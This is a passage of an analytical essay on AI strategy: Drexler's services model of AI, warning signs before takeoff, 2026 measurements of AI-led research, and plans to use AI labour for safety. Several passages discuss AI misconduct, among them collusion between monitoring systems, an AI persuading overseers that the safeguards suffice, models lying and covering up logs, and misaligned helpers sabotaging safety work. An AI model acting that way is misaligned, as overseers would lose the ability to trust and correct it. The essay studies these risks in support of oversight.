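Their simplest argument is that agents are more useful. Alexander thought that if an agent could achieve more than a collection of services, there would be pressure to build one, and he said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Many people who objected to a draft of his review cited the writer Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Alexander also suggested that agency might be part of thinking well. People decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to try first. A system that makes such choices may learn more than one that waits for someone to give it the right information.

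Drexler replied that customers pay for what a system does, and that they can get the same results from services with limited tasks. He accepted that AI would have to make fast tactical decisions, in a battle for example. But he argued that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, from which a leader could choose in seconds. Leaders could also approve plans for very fast responses in advance, as they already do for nuclear retaliation. He expected people with power to keep it rather than hand it to AI.

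This explains well why a president would want the final say over a war, but it applies less well to ordinary business. Suppose AI systems bring a manager 200 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours, so she will let the systems make most of them, and a competitor who checks even fewer may get ahead. Individuals may also want systems that society doesn't need. An AI system that makes money without supervision could earn its owner a fortune even if the world gains very little from it. Drexler acknowledged that systems of this kind would pose particularly difficult problems.

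Another objection is that one general learner might beat many narrow services. Some tasks have few past examples to learn from, such as Alexander's example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense drawn from knowing about thousands of other things. Drexler agreed that AI would need broad knowledge for such tasks, but said that a system could have it and still provide a service, as the translator does. He found it plausible that researchers would discover general learning methods, but doubted that it made sense to train a single system to do everything. In his 2018 talk he asked what reward could teach one system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. He expected better results from combining parts that had each learned one thing well.

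Some critics argue that if developers divide intelligence into services, either they lose the most important part of it and the services are too weak to matter, or one service is intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. This argument depends on the assumption that high intelligence brings dangerous goals with it. Drexler rejects that assumption, and a general model could in principle be part of every service without having any lasting goal.

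General-purpose models would shorten the period when only services exist, even if he is right about goals. Turning hundreds of narrow services into a capable agent would be a large engineering project. If one model already has all the abilities, making it an agent may take only a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out.

The period could also end without anyone deciding to build a powerful agent, if services that work together began to behave like one, much as a company may pursue growth for decades although each employee has a limited job. Drexler called for research on how to avoid this. His main safeguard is to give AI systems opposing roles, so that some propose plans while others compete with them, criticise the plans or monitor the results. He argues in his 2026 essay that systems can collude only if they share an improper goal, and that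 opposing roles, varied training and limits on communication all make collusion less likely.

The protection this gives depends on how different the systems are. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous plan in a thousand gets past all three, but if they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, one in ten does. A company that wants to save money will be tempted to use one model for every role, which would remove most of the protection Drexler hopes for.

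### How well has the model held up?

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. By 2023 much better language models were in wide use, and Drexler reconsidered his ideas. He thought his account still fitted reality quite well, but he admitted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions.

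He accepted that general agents might therefore be easier to build than he had thought. In 2019 he had argued that putting so many abilities into one system would be very complicated, and he now thought language models had significantly weakened that argument but not refuted it. He also noted that a language model may have no goals of its own but still play the role of a system that has them, including one that plans to conquer the world. He still expected careless, malicious or power-hungry people to be the greatest threat.

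Several of Drexler's other expectations have come true. AI companies train models, release fixed versions and sell access to them. AI does a growing share of AI research, and the laboratories got this far without a single agent that rewrites itself. Language models can also predict fairly well what people would approve of, which Drexler had hoped would help keep AI plans within acceptable limits. In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with the main idea, saying he sensed before ChatGPT that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as a mysterious independent agent.

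Drexler wrote in 2026 that the field had continued in the direction he described. Developers increasingly combined several AI components in one system, and the products they called "agentic" mostly organised limited tasks. Some of the year's most impressive work fits this account. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. These systems are agents by the definition in Drexler's 2018 talk, because they plan and act to reach a goal. But their jobs had clear limits, and his model always allowed for agents with limited jobs.

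He was wrong about specialisation. To explain the model, Alexander compared services to cars, cranes and guns, which are separate machines even though one human body can run, lift and fight. He said nobody would be able to ask a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket. By late 2026 the same general AI model could help with both. Genewein and colleagues write that the specialists in today's groups of AI systems are often one general model with different instructions, and that such groups often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

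Cost could still lead to more specialisation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best general models are far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose cheaper models that are good enough. But prices are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year, which would turn a $100 job into a $6 one within two years. A specialised model might still be worth having for a company that runs millions of small tasks a day, but it will often make sense for a drug company with one hard problem to pay more for the best general model.

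The mistake about specialisation also undermined Drexler's prediction that services would cover nearly every task at a superhuman level before general agents became practical. But general models came first, and developers turned them into agents while many services were still unreliable or missing. Companies now sell the same models as services and as agents, which work alone or in large teams.

### General ability from groups of agents

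Drexler's idea that a collection of systems could be generally intelligent doesn't depend on agents arriving late. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A fourth assigns these tasks and combines the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

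For this to happen on a large scale, agents need ways to find and communicate with one another. Companies have begun to agree on technical standards for connecting agents to tools and to other agents. If connecting agents and fitting them into a business remains expensive, the network will grow slowly, as the use of electricity and computers did. Businesses needed years of reorganisation before they benefited from either. If it becomes very cheap, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

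The change could also be sudden. A thousand agents might have all the skills for a difficult project between them but no good way of dividing up the work. A better coordinating program could then let them complete it, without any change to the individual agents. Tomašev and colleagues think a group might manage without a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills from one another. The group could also hire people for tasks that need physical work or rare expertise, and the researchers would still count it as AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the objectives themselves.

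A large uncontrolled example appeared soon afterwards on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another. According to Clark's *Import AI 443* (February 2026), it was the first community of agents to combine large scale with the messiness of the real world. Clark asks what will happen when agents on such a site have a currency for trading, or when they offer people money to do tasks. Tomašev and colleagues expect these features to hold an economy of agents together. But tens of thousands of agents exchanging messages could still be no more capable than one of them. Tomašev and colleagues propose testing whether the group regularly solves problems that none of its members can solve, in a wide enough range of subjects.

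Genewein and colleagues consider a later stage, in which each agent already has human-level general ability and a group of them becomes superintelligent. Human organisations achieve more than individuals because people can work in parallel and specialise. AI organisations might have further advantages. The AI head of a company could in a sense talk to every employee, without layers of managers passing information up and down. A group could also improve over time, because specialisation would make it more efficient and it could use the resources it saved to run more agents, which would allow further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues don't know how important this cycle will be, since today's groups of AI agents gain so little from specialisation. They also leave open how much copies of one model can add to each other's thinking.

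Under both proposals, the change may have no clear date, which is their most troubling feature for people deciding when to act. A laboratory can test a single model before releasing it, but if general ability comes from a network, every member could pass its tests while the network became far more capable than anyone realised. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Without such measurements, a funder who plans to start spending once a powerful agent exists might wait too long, because there might never be a single powerful agent.

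### Is any of the services-only period left?

The first few years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 were probably the closest the world has come to Drexler's services-only period. Language models could answer questions and write text, but they were poor at carrying out long tasks by themselves. Even in December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks, meaning they tended to fail at work that would take a person longer. The period brought useful services, but not the superhuman help with safety that Drexler hoped people would have before they faced capable agents. It has now ended, since agents are doing jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

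Today's agents still can't take over the world, and AI can help with safety research in the meantime. But Drexler's model gives little reason to expect this period to be long. He thought powerful agents would arrive some time after AI services because they would be harder to build and hardly more useful. Now a company can get closer to a powerful agent by giving its existing systems longer tasks, more authority and less supervision, and each new generation of models makes this more tempting.

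Drexler always meant CAIS partly as a recommendation, and it is still useful as one. A company can give each agent a budget and a finishing point, use different models as critics, and require a person to approve important decisions. The charity's drug project would work much the same way if one general model performed all the services, as long as the charity kept these limits. But these limits now depend on what companies and governments choose to do, so someone has to argue for them while agents are spreading.

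Leaving research on agents until later is also much harder to justify. Someone who decided in 2019 to wait for AI services before studying how to control agents would now have a good deal of AI help, but she would be starting when agents already write much of the code for the next generation of AI.

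## Will there be warning signs, and will anyone act on them?

People who save money or effort for the pre-takeoff window have to recognise that it has opened and act before it closes. Suppose a dollar does five times as much good in the window as it does now. Saving it is better only if the chance of spending it in time is above 20%. A funder with a 50% chance of recognising the window, and then a 30% chance of getting the money to useful projects before it closes, has only a 15% chance overall and would do better to spend the money now.

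A *warning sign* is an observable event or measurement suggesting that takeoff or a specific danger is near. A well-known worry about relying on warning signs is that people won't agree on what they mean.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay featured in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*. He begins with experiments by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm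 people.

A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected plenty of warning signs from AI, but he predicted that until someone had a working AGI, there would be none that everyone accepted as a reason to act.

His reasons are partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could produce a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed project knows. If people at the front of a field can be so wrong, everyone else is even less likely to predict a breakthrough.

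People can also disagree about what a milestone shows. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Sceptics can say of almost any new achievement that the task was easier than it seemed. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. He took this to mean that their confident talk about distant dates wasn't based on any real model of progress.

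The argument matters most for plans that need many people to act together, such as a treaty. A single foundation could adopt a rule today, without anyone else's agreement, to release half its reserves once AI leads half the research at any major AI company. Writing the rule down early would also guard against procrastination. Yudkowsky had noticed that donors who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" when that year came. He complained that nobody who proposed waiting for a sign had made a convincing case for which sign it would be, how much time it would leave and which projects should start only then.

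### Why economic growth is a poor signal

Statisticians already measure economic growth, and faster growth would be hard to dismiss as a warning sign. But Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that it could come too late. In his account, faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of advances in AI, and each requires certain abilities and follows them after a delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

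The point of no return could come first for several reasons. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. Kokotajlo imagines an AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. A government or a large company could easily afford the roughly $365 million a year, but the system would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the whole economy would also require designing and testing new products, building factories and competing with established firms.

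An AI system with bad intentions might succeed just by convincing the people in charge that the existing safeguards work and that those asking for more are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.

Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison and says the point of no return could equally come years after growth speeds up.

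Paul Christiano remained unconvinced when they discussed it, because he expected companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so that each generation would affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. This is plausible for software, which a company can send to millions of customers in a day, but less so for robots, or for hospitals and banks that must reorganise before they can use AI well.

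Economic statistics may also miss some of the change. A commenter on Wiblin's summary of his interview with Cotra pointed out that GDP counts goods at their market prices. AI has produced an enormous number of images and videos, but their prices are so low that they add almost nothing to GDP.

Recent experience supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument, that AI's abilities can run well ahead of economic growth. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI's abilities had advanced much faster than most forecasters expected over the previous 18 months, while its effects on GDP and employment were still not large. These figures don't show whether the point of no return would also come before growth.

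### What Cotra would measure

Earlier signs would have to come from inside AI companies. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that companies should regularly report how good their best systems are and how they use those systems. She has since joined METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

She proposes that companies publish the highest score any of their models has reached on each important benchmark, perhaps every three months. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, but the danger could begin earlier if they used an unreleased model to speed up their own research. In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a fast takeoff, the leading company keeps its best systems private and sells products only slightly better than its competitors'. Publishing scores on a fixed schedule would reveal such a gap.

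Cotra would also track the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Companies often announce how much of their code AI writes, but this is a poor measure of speed if people still check it all. Suppose a change takes a programmer four hours to write and a colleague one hour to review. If AI writes it instantly, the process becomes five times as fast, and only handing over the review can make it faster still. For the same reason, she wants to know how much management and approval companies have given to AI. This share would show both how capable the systems are and how far people trust them.

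The most direct measure is how much AI speeds up research. A company could give a new tool to some teams before others and compare their output. It could also ask staff how much time AI saves them, although Cotra sees serious limits to such reports. METR compared how quickly software developers finished tasks with and without AI, and found that AI slowed them down. Cotra didn't expect that result to last, but it showed why good benchmark scores can't replace measurements of real work.

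Another weakness of benchmarks as warning signs is that progress on them follows an S-curve. Scores rise quickly, then level off near 100%, and researchers build a harder test. When she spoke, Cotra thought a model could get full marks on every existing benchmark and still be unable to take over the world, so a perfect score wouldn't lead anyone to sound the alarm.

AI has since reached the limits of tests even faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results, on which AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic says public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

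Cotra thinks the clearest sign would be a company seeing its researchers make discoveries faster than before, but she calls this a very late signal. She thought automated AI R&D might come only about twelve months before superintelligence. If companies report every three months and outsiders need another month to understand the figures, a third of that time could pass before anyone raises the alarm, or two thirds if superintelligence comes six months after automated AI R&D.

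She also wants companies to report their worst safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and then covering up the logs.

### Why report to the public?

Rob Wiblin suggested giving sensitive figures to a government agency with the power to demand them and keep them secret. He had worked at an Australian agency that could require almost any document from a company. Cotra thought this was better than no reporting but probably much worse than publication, because an agency might have only 10 or 50 people on the subject and the best things to measure will keep changing. She wanted outside scientists to argue about what the figures mean and which results should trigger an alarm.

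Publication also addresses Yudkowsky's problem. Cotra compared the alarm she has in mind to the public reaction to COVID-19, or to the weeks of argument after Joe Biden's poor debate in 2024 that ended when he left the presidential race. She doubted that a small group of officials could have brought that about. It would help if well-known sceptics could look at the data themselves. She mentioned Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting predictions of explosive progress. If he changed his mind, it would carry weight with people who distrust AI safety researchers.

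Leaks that spread as rumours at San Francisco parties may tell safety researchers what is coming, but Cotra thought they would not persuade governments in Washington, London or Brussels to do anything costly.

Companies have reasons to keep these figures private. If a company's research is going unusually fast, competitors will try to copy it, and if it is going slowly, investors may lose confidence. Reports of lying models are also embarrassing. Cotra suggested that an outside body could combine the companies' figures into an anonymous industry total, but there are so few leading companies that people might guess which figures came from which company.

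### What the law requires

Cotra described California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as mainly about transparency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. They must normally report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

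SB 53 partly covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the same office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the public has no right to see these summaries, so the summaries can't start the open argument Cotra wants. The law also doesn't require companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores, the share of code that AI reviews or the speed of their research.

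The definition of an incident is narrow too. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could therefore see smaller failures that would interest safety researchers without having to report any.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee the developers. The agreed start date is January 1, 2027, so anyone who wanted to know how fast AI research was moving in 2026 depended mainly on what companies chose to publish.

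### What the measurements showed in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work.

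A foundation that planned to act once Claude led 50% of the work might have only a few months to prepare. In February Claude led at most one piece of work for every 99 that people led, and by August it led about one for every three. If that ratio rose by the same factor over the next six months, Claude would lead about 92% of the work by February 2027. This is a rough projection from only two measurements, and the remaining work may be much harder to hand over.

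The figure is also uncertain because Anthropic used ratings from its own models to decide which work Claude had led. Those models may misjudge the importance of the human contribution, and newer ones may apply the definition differently. The direction of the change is easier to trust than the exact share, because only a very large rating error could make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% to 26%.

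Other figures show the same trend. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose what to do next at difficult moments in real research. Claude's choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The length of task that AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

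The effect on the overall speed of research was smaller. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work. If AI did that quarter instantly and the rest of the work took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. Waiting for computing power to run experiments would also slow research.

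People who study such figures disagree about them. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times as much as it had before overall progress doubled in speed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if AI had the same effect as making every employee work about five times as fast, and cites a forecasting model's figure of around eight. If staff really were four times as productive, doubling would take a gain of about 40 times on Anthropic's estimate, which is a long way off, but only about five times on the author's, which is close. The author doubts that the fourfold gain is real and says that it would radically shorten his timelines if it were.

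Staff surveys can't settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. The report's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

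METR published this review in May, three months after the risk report. Anthropic's later estimates suggest that between February and August, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it. A careful outside review of a twice-yearly report can therefore be largely out of date by the time it comes out.

### How much warning did forecasters give?

A threshold is useful only if people can roughly predict how much time will be left after AI reaches it. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Many of his examples come from a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

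| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
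| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about progress than most of the panel, so the typical forecasts for the two tests were even further off. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd says that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that what these leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months.

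The mathematics result is the most worrying for anyone who expects a long warning. The researchers in that survey had published at leading conferences, and their median forecast was wrong by almost three decades. Todd had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast.

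Forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters because people preparing for AI-assisted attacks would have thought they had more time than they did.

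In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in progress would last, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He attributes many of his misses to this. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and he says his forecasts improved once he corrected for the mistake. Planners can similarly treat the median forecast as rather late and decide what they would do if AI reached that point in half the time. Surveys of arrival dates need the same caution, since respondents have expected even much nearer events to come later than they did.

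### Did anyone act?

OpenAI gave the clearest response to a warning sign in 2026. After one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

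In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). A leading company can therefore stop some of its most valuable work at short notice, even while racing strong competitors.

The September pause was an easy case in some respects. The model's access to the internet was a definite event on OpenAI's own systems, and the company could respond without anyone else's agreement. The pause also lasted only eleven days. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in that time. A gradual rise in the share of research that AI leads is much harder to act on, because no particular day stands out as the one to stop. A company that stopped for a year would also give its competitors time to overtake it.

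AI companies have also started to let outsiders watch for gradual changes. In its September post, Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, according to its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

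METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much these conditions can matter. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other companies speed up. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

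Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, and it describes the problem Cotra predicted. A company's competitors would want evidence that it has found ways to make AI research much faster. An assessment by METR makes it harder for Anthropic to mislead the public about its progress, and readers can see where the gaps are. But a sceptic such as Narayanan still can't examine the most important evidence, so he has to decide how far to trust METR.

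METR reported that even with full access, researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that people close to the evidence would still disagree about what it meant. His prediction that heads of major AI research groups would go on dismissing the danger almost until the end has held up less well, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development at the frontier.

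An evaluator can report a danger but can't make the company respond. Every major AI company plans to use AI to help make later AI safe, but according to Wiblin's summary of the Cotra interview, none had committed to using a specific share of its AI labour for that work during crunch time. Without such a commitment, a regulator who learned that Claude was leading 60% of Anthropic's research would have no agreed figure for how much of that effort should move to safety.

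## What would people do in the window, and how could it go wrong?

A company whose AI systems can do AI research has a large new workforce that could also do other work. Ajeya Cotra would move as much of this labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from later generations of AI. She told 80,000 Hours that the first such systems could help people align and control the next generation, which could then help with the one after that.

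Alignment comes first in Cotra's plan because everything else depends on it. AI systems that are good at finding security flaws could also search power grids and weapons systems for them, and fix them before attackers with similar systems found them. Others could work on detecting new pathogens and producing treatments. Cotra also hopes that AI could improve how people make decisions together, for example by searching a vast number of possible policies for ones that opposing sides would accept.

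Many of the people most worried about AI dismiss this plan because it relies on AI to solve a problem that AI creates. Cotra replies that people have often handled a technology's dangers by using the same technology. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police have cars too. Hackers use computers, but computers also run the software that detects hacking. She accepts that AI is a harder case because there may be only a year or so to get it right.

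### What the companies have written

Cotra finds some version of this plan in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though some are more explicit than others about a period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said OpenAI already planned to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

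OpenAI aims to have something similar, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (2026) says that this system could also do safety research, and that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes building the automated researcher and working with it on alignment as part of the company's most urgent task. He also says that defence against other AI will be a primary focus when OpenAI deploys its models.

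Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

These documents confirm that the idea is still central, at least at OpenAI, but neither of OpenAI's documents specifies how much of the automated researcher's time would go to safety.

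### What has to be true for the plan to work

Cotra's plan rests on four assumptions:

- Without any drastic slowdown, there will be at least six to twelve months when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but people can still control it.
- People will notice that this period has begun, or is about to.
- The AI systems will be good at more than AI research.
- People will be able to rely on the work these systems do.

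A sudden takeoff would break the first two. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some level of general ability, people would probably not notice until it was too late. Progress so far has been fast but not that sudden. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and found it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace takes about six months, which still leaves time to respond but doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

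### What if AI is good at the wrong things?

Cotra describes how a jump could follow months of clear warning. AI systems might become brilliant at AI research but remain useless for everything else, much as AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins but can't reason about the wider world. They might then find, by something close to blind search, a training method that quickly produced a general superintelligence. People would have known for six months that the window was open but had no AI able to help them.

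A milder form of this problem, in which AI lags behind at negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy, seems more likely. Pachocki's essay gives two reasons to expect it. Current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Companies also choose what to improve. OpenAI, for example, believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but gives this lower priority because it considers automated AI research and alignment more urgent.

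Much of alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and AI already does this kind of work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, an agent searched the literature, proposed a way to retrain a model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the test scores to improve its approach. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

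An earlier Anthropic demonstration suggests the same. The Next Web reports that nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

In both cases the agents could use a score to check whether they were making progress. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests partly for this reason, and they contrast these faults with alignment problems where people struggle to judge whether an answer is right. The results therefore support giving AI a lot of well-defined safety work now, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could solve problems that nobody has a good test for.

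Cotra thinks people could use the window to make AI systems' abilities less uneven. Systems that are good at AI research could work on making others better at biodefence or moral philosophy. This should be easier for biodefence, where laboratory results can show whether a treatment works, than for philosophy, where people disagree about what a good answer looks like.

Dangerous abilities may also arrive before protective ones. Someone might train a specialised model to design viruses before any AI could plan a defence, which takes broader knowledge of medicine and society. Labour redirected to defence would then come too late, which is one reason Cotra wants people to start now on stockpiles and other work with a long lead time.

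### What if the helpers are misaligned?

Rob Wiblin suggested to Cotra that alignment was the worst job to give an AI system that might be working against people, and that other problems would be safer. Cotra disagreed, arguing that the system's work on other problems couldn't be trusted either. A system that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do biodefence badly. It would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, because clearer thinking might help them discover that it was misaligned.

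Anyone using AI they do not fully trust needs safeguards against dishonest or dangerous work. Cotra points out that checking everything slows the work down, while checking too little may give the AI systems a chance to take over.

OpenAI's figures suggest that research agents still need a lot of human attention. In the six months to mid-August 2026, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, 100,000 AI researchers would need about 32,000 people working alongside them. A company with far fewer staff could use that many AI researchers only if they needed much less supervision than today's agents.

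In the worst version of this failure, misaligned systems would help with AI research but deliberately do poor work on safety. Cotra hopes that companies would have to report this publicly and that the news would lead people to slow AI down. That would give people more time, but they would have to solve the problems without AI help. She is fairly optimistic that the first systems won't sabotage safety work in this way, because she thinks that with suitable precautions people can get useful work out of AI that falls well short of superintelligence.

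### Would companies really redirect the labour?

Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that companies never carry it out on a large scale. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would face enormous pressure to stay ahead of competitors. It might have the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people and assign only 100 of them to safety.

A company might also be tempted to sell its AI labour to customers, who mostly don't want to pay for biodefence. Or its leaders might keep the labour to themselves and try to build up enough power to challenge governments. Cotra calls this strategy evil but says she can't rule it out.

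The table shows the effects of different choices over a 12-month window. It assumes that the workforce stays at 100,000, that each AI system does as much work as one human researcher, and that people did 5,000 researcher-years of protective work before the window opened.

| Share of AI labour on protective work | Researcher-years of protective work in 12 months | Total including earlier work | If the company takes three months to start |
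|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 5,100 | 5,075 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 15,000 | 12,500 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 55,000 | 42,500 |

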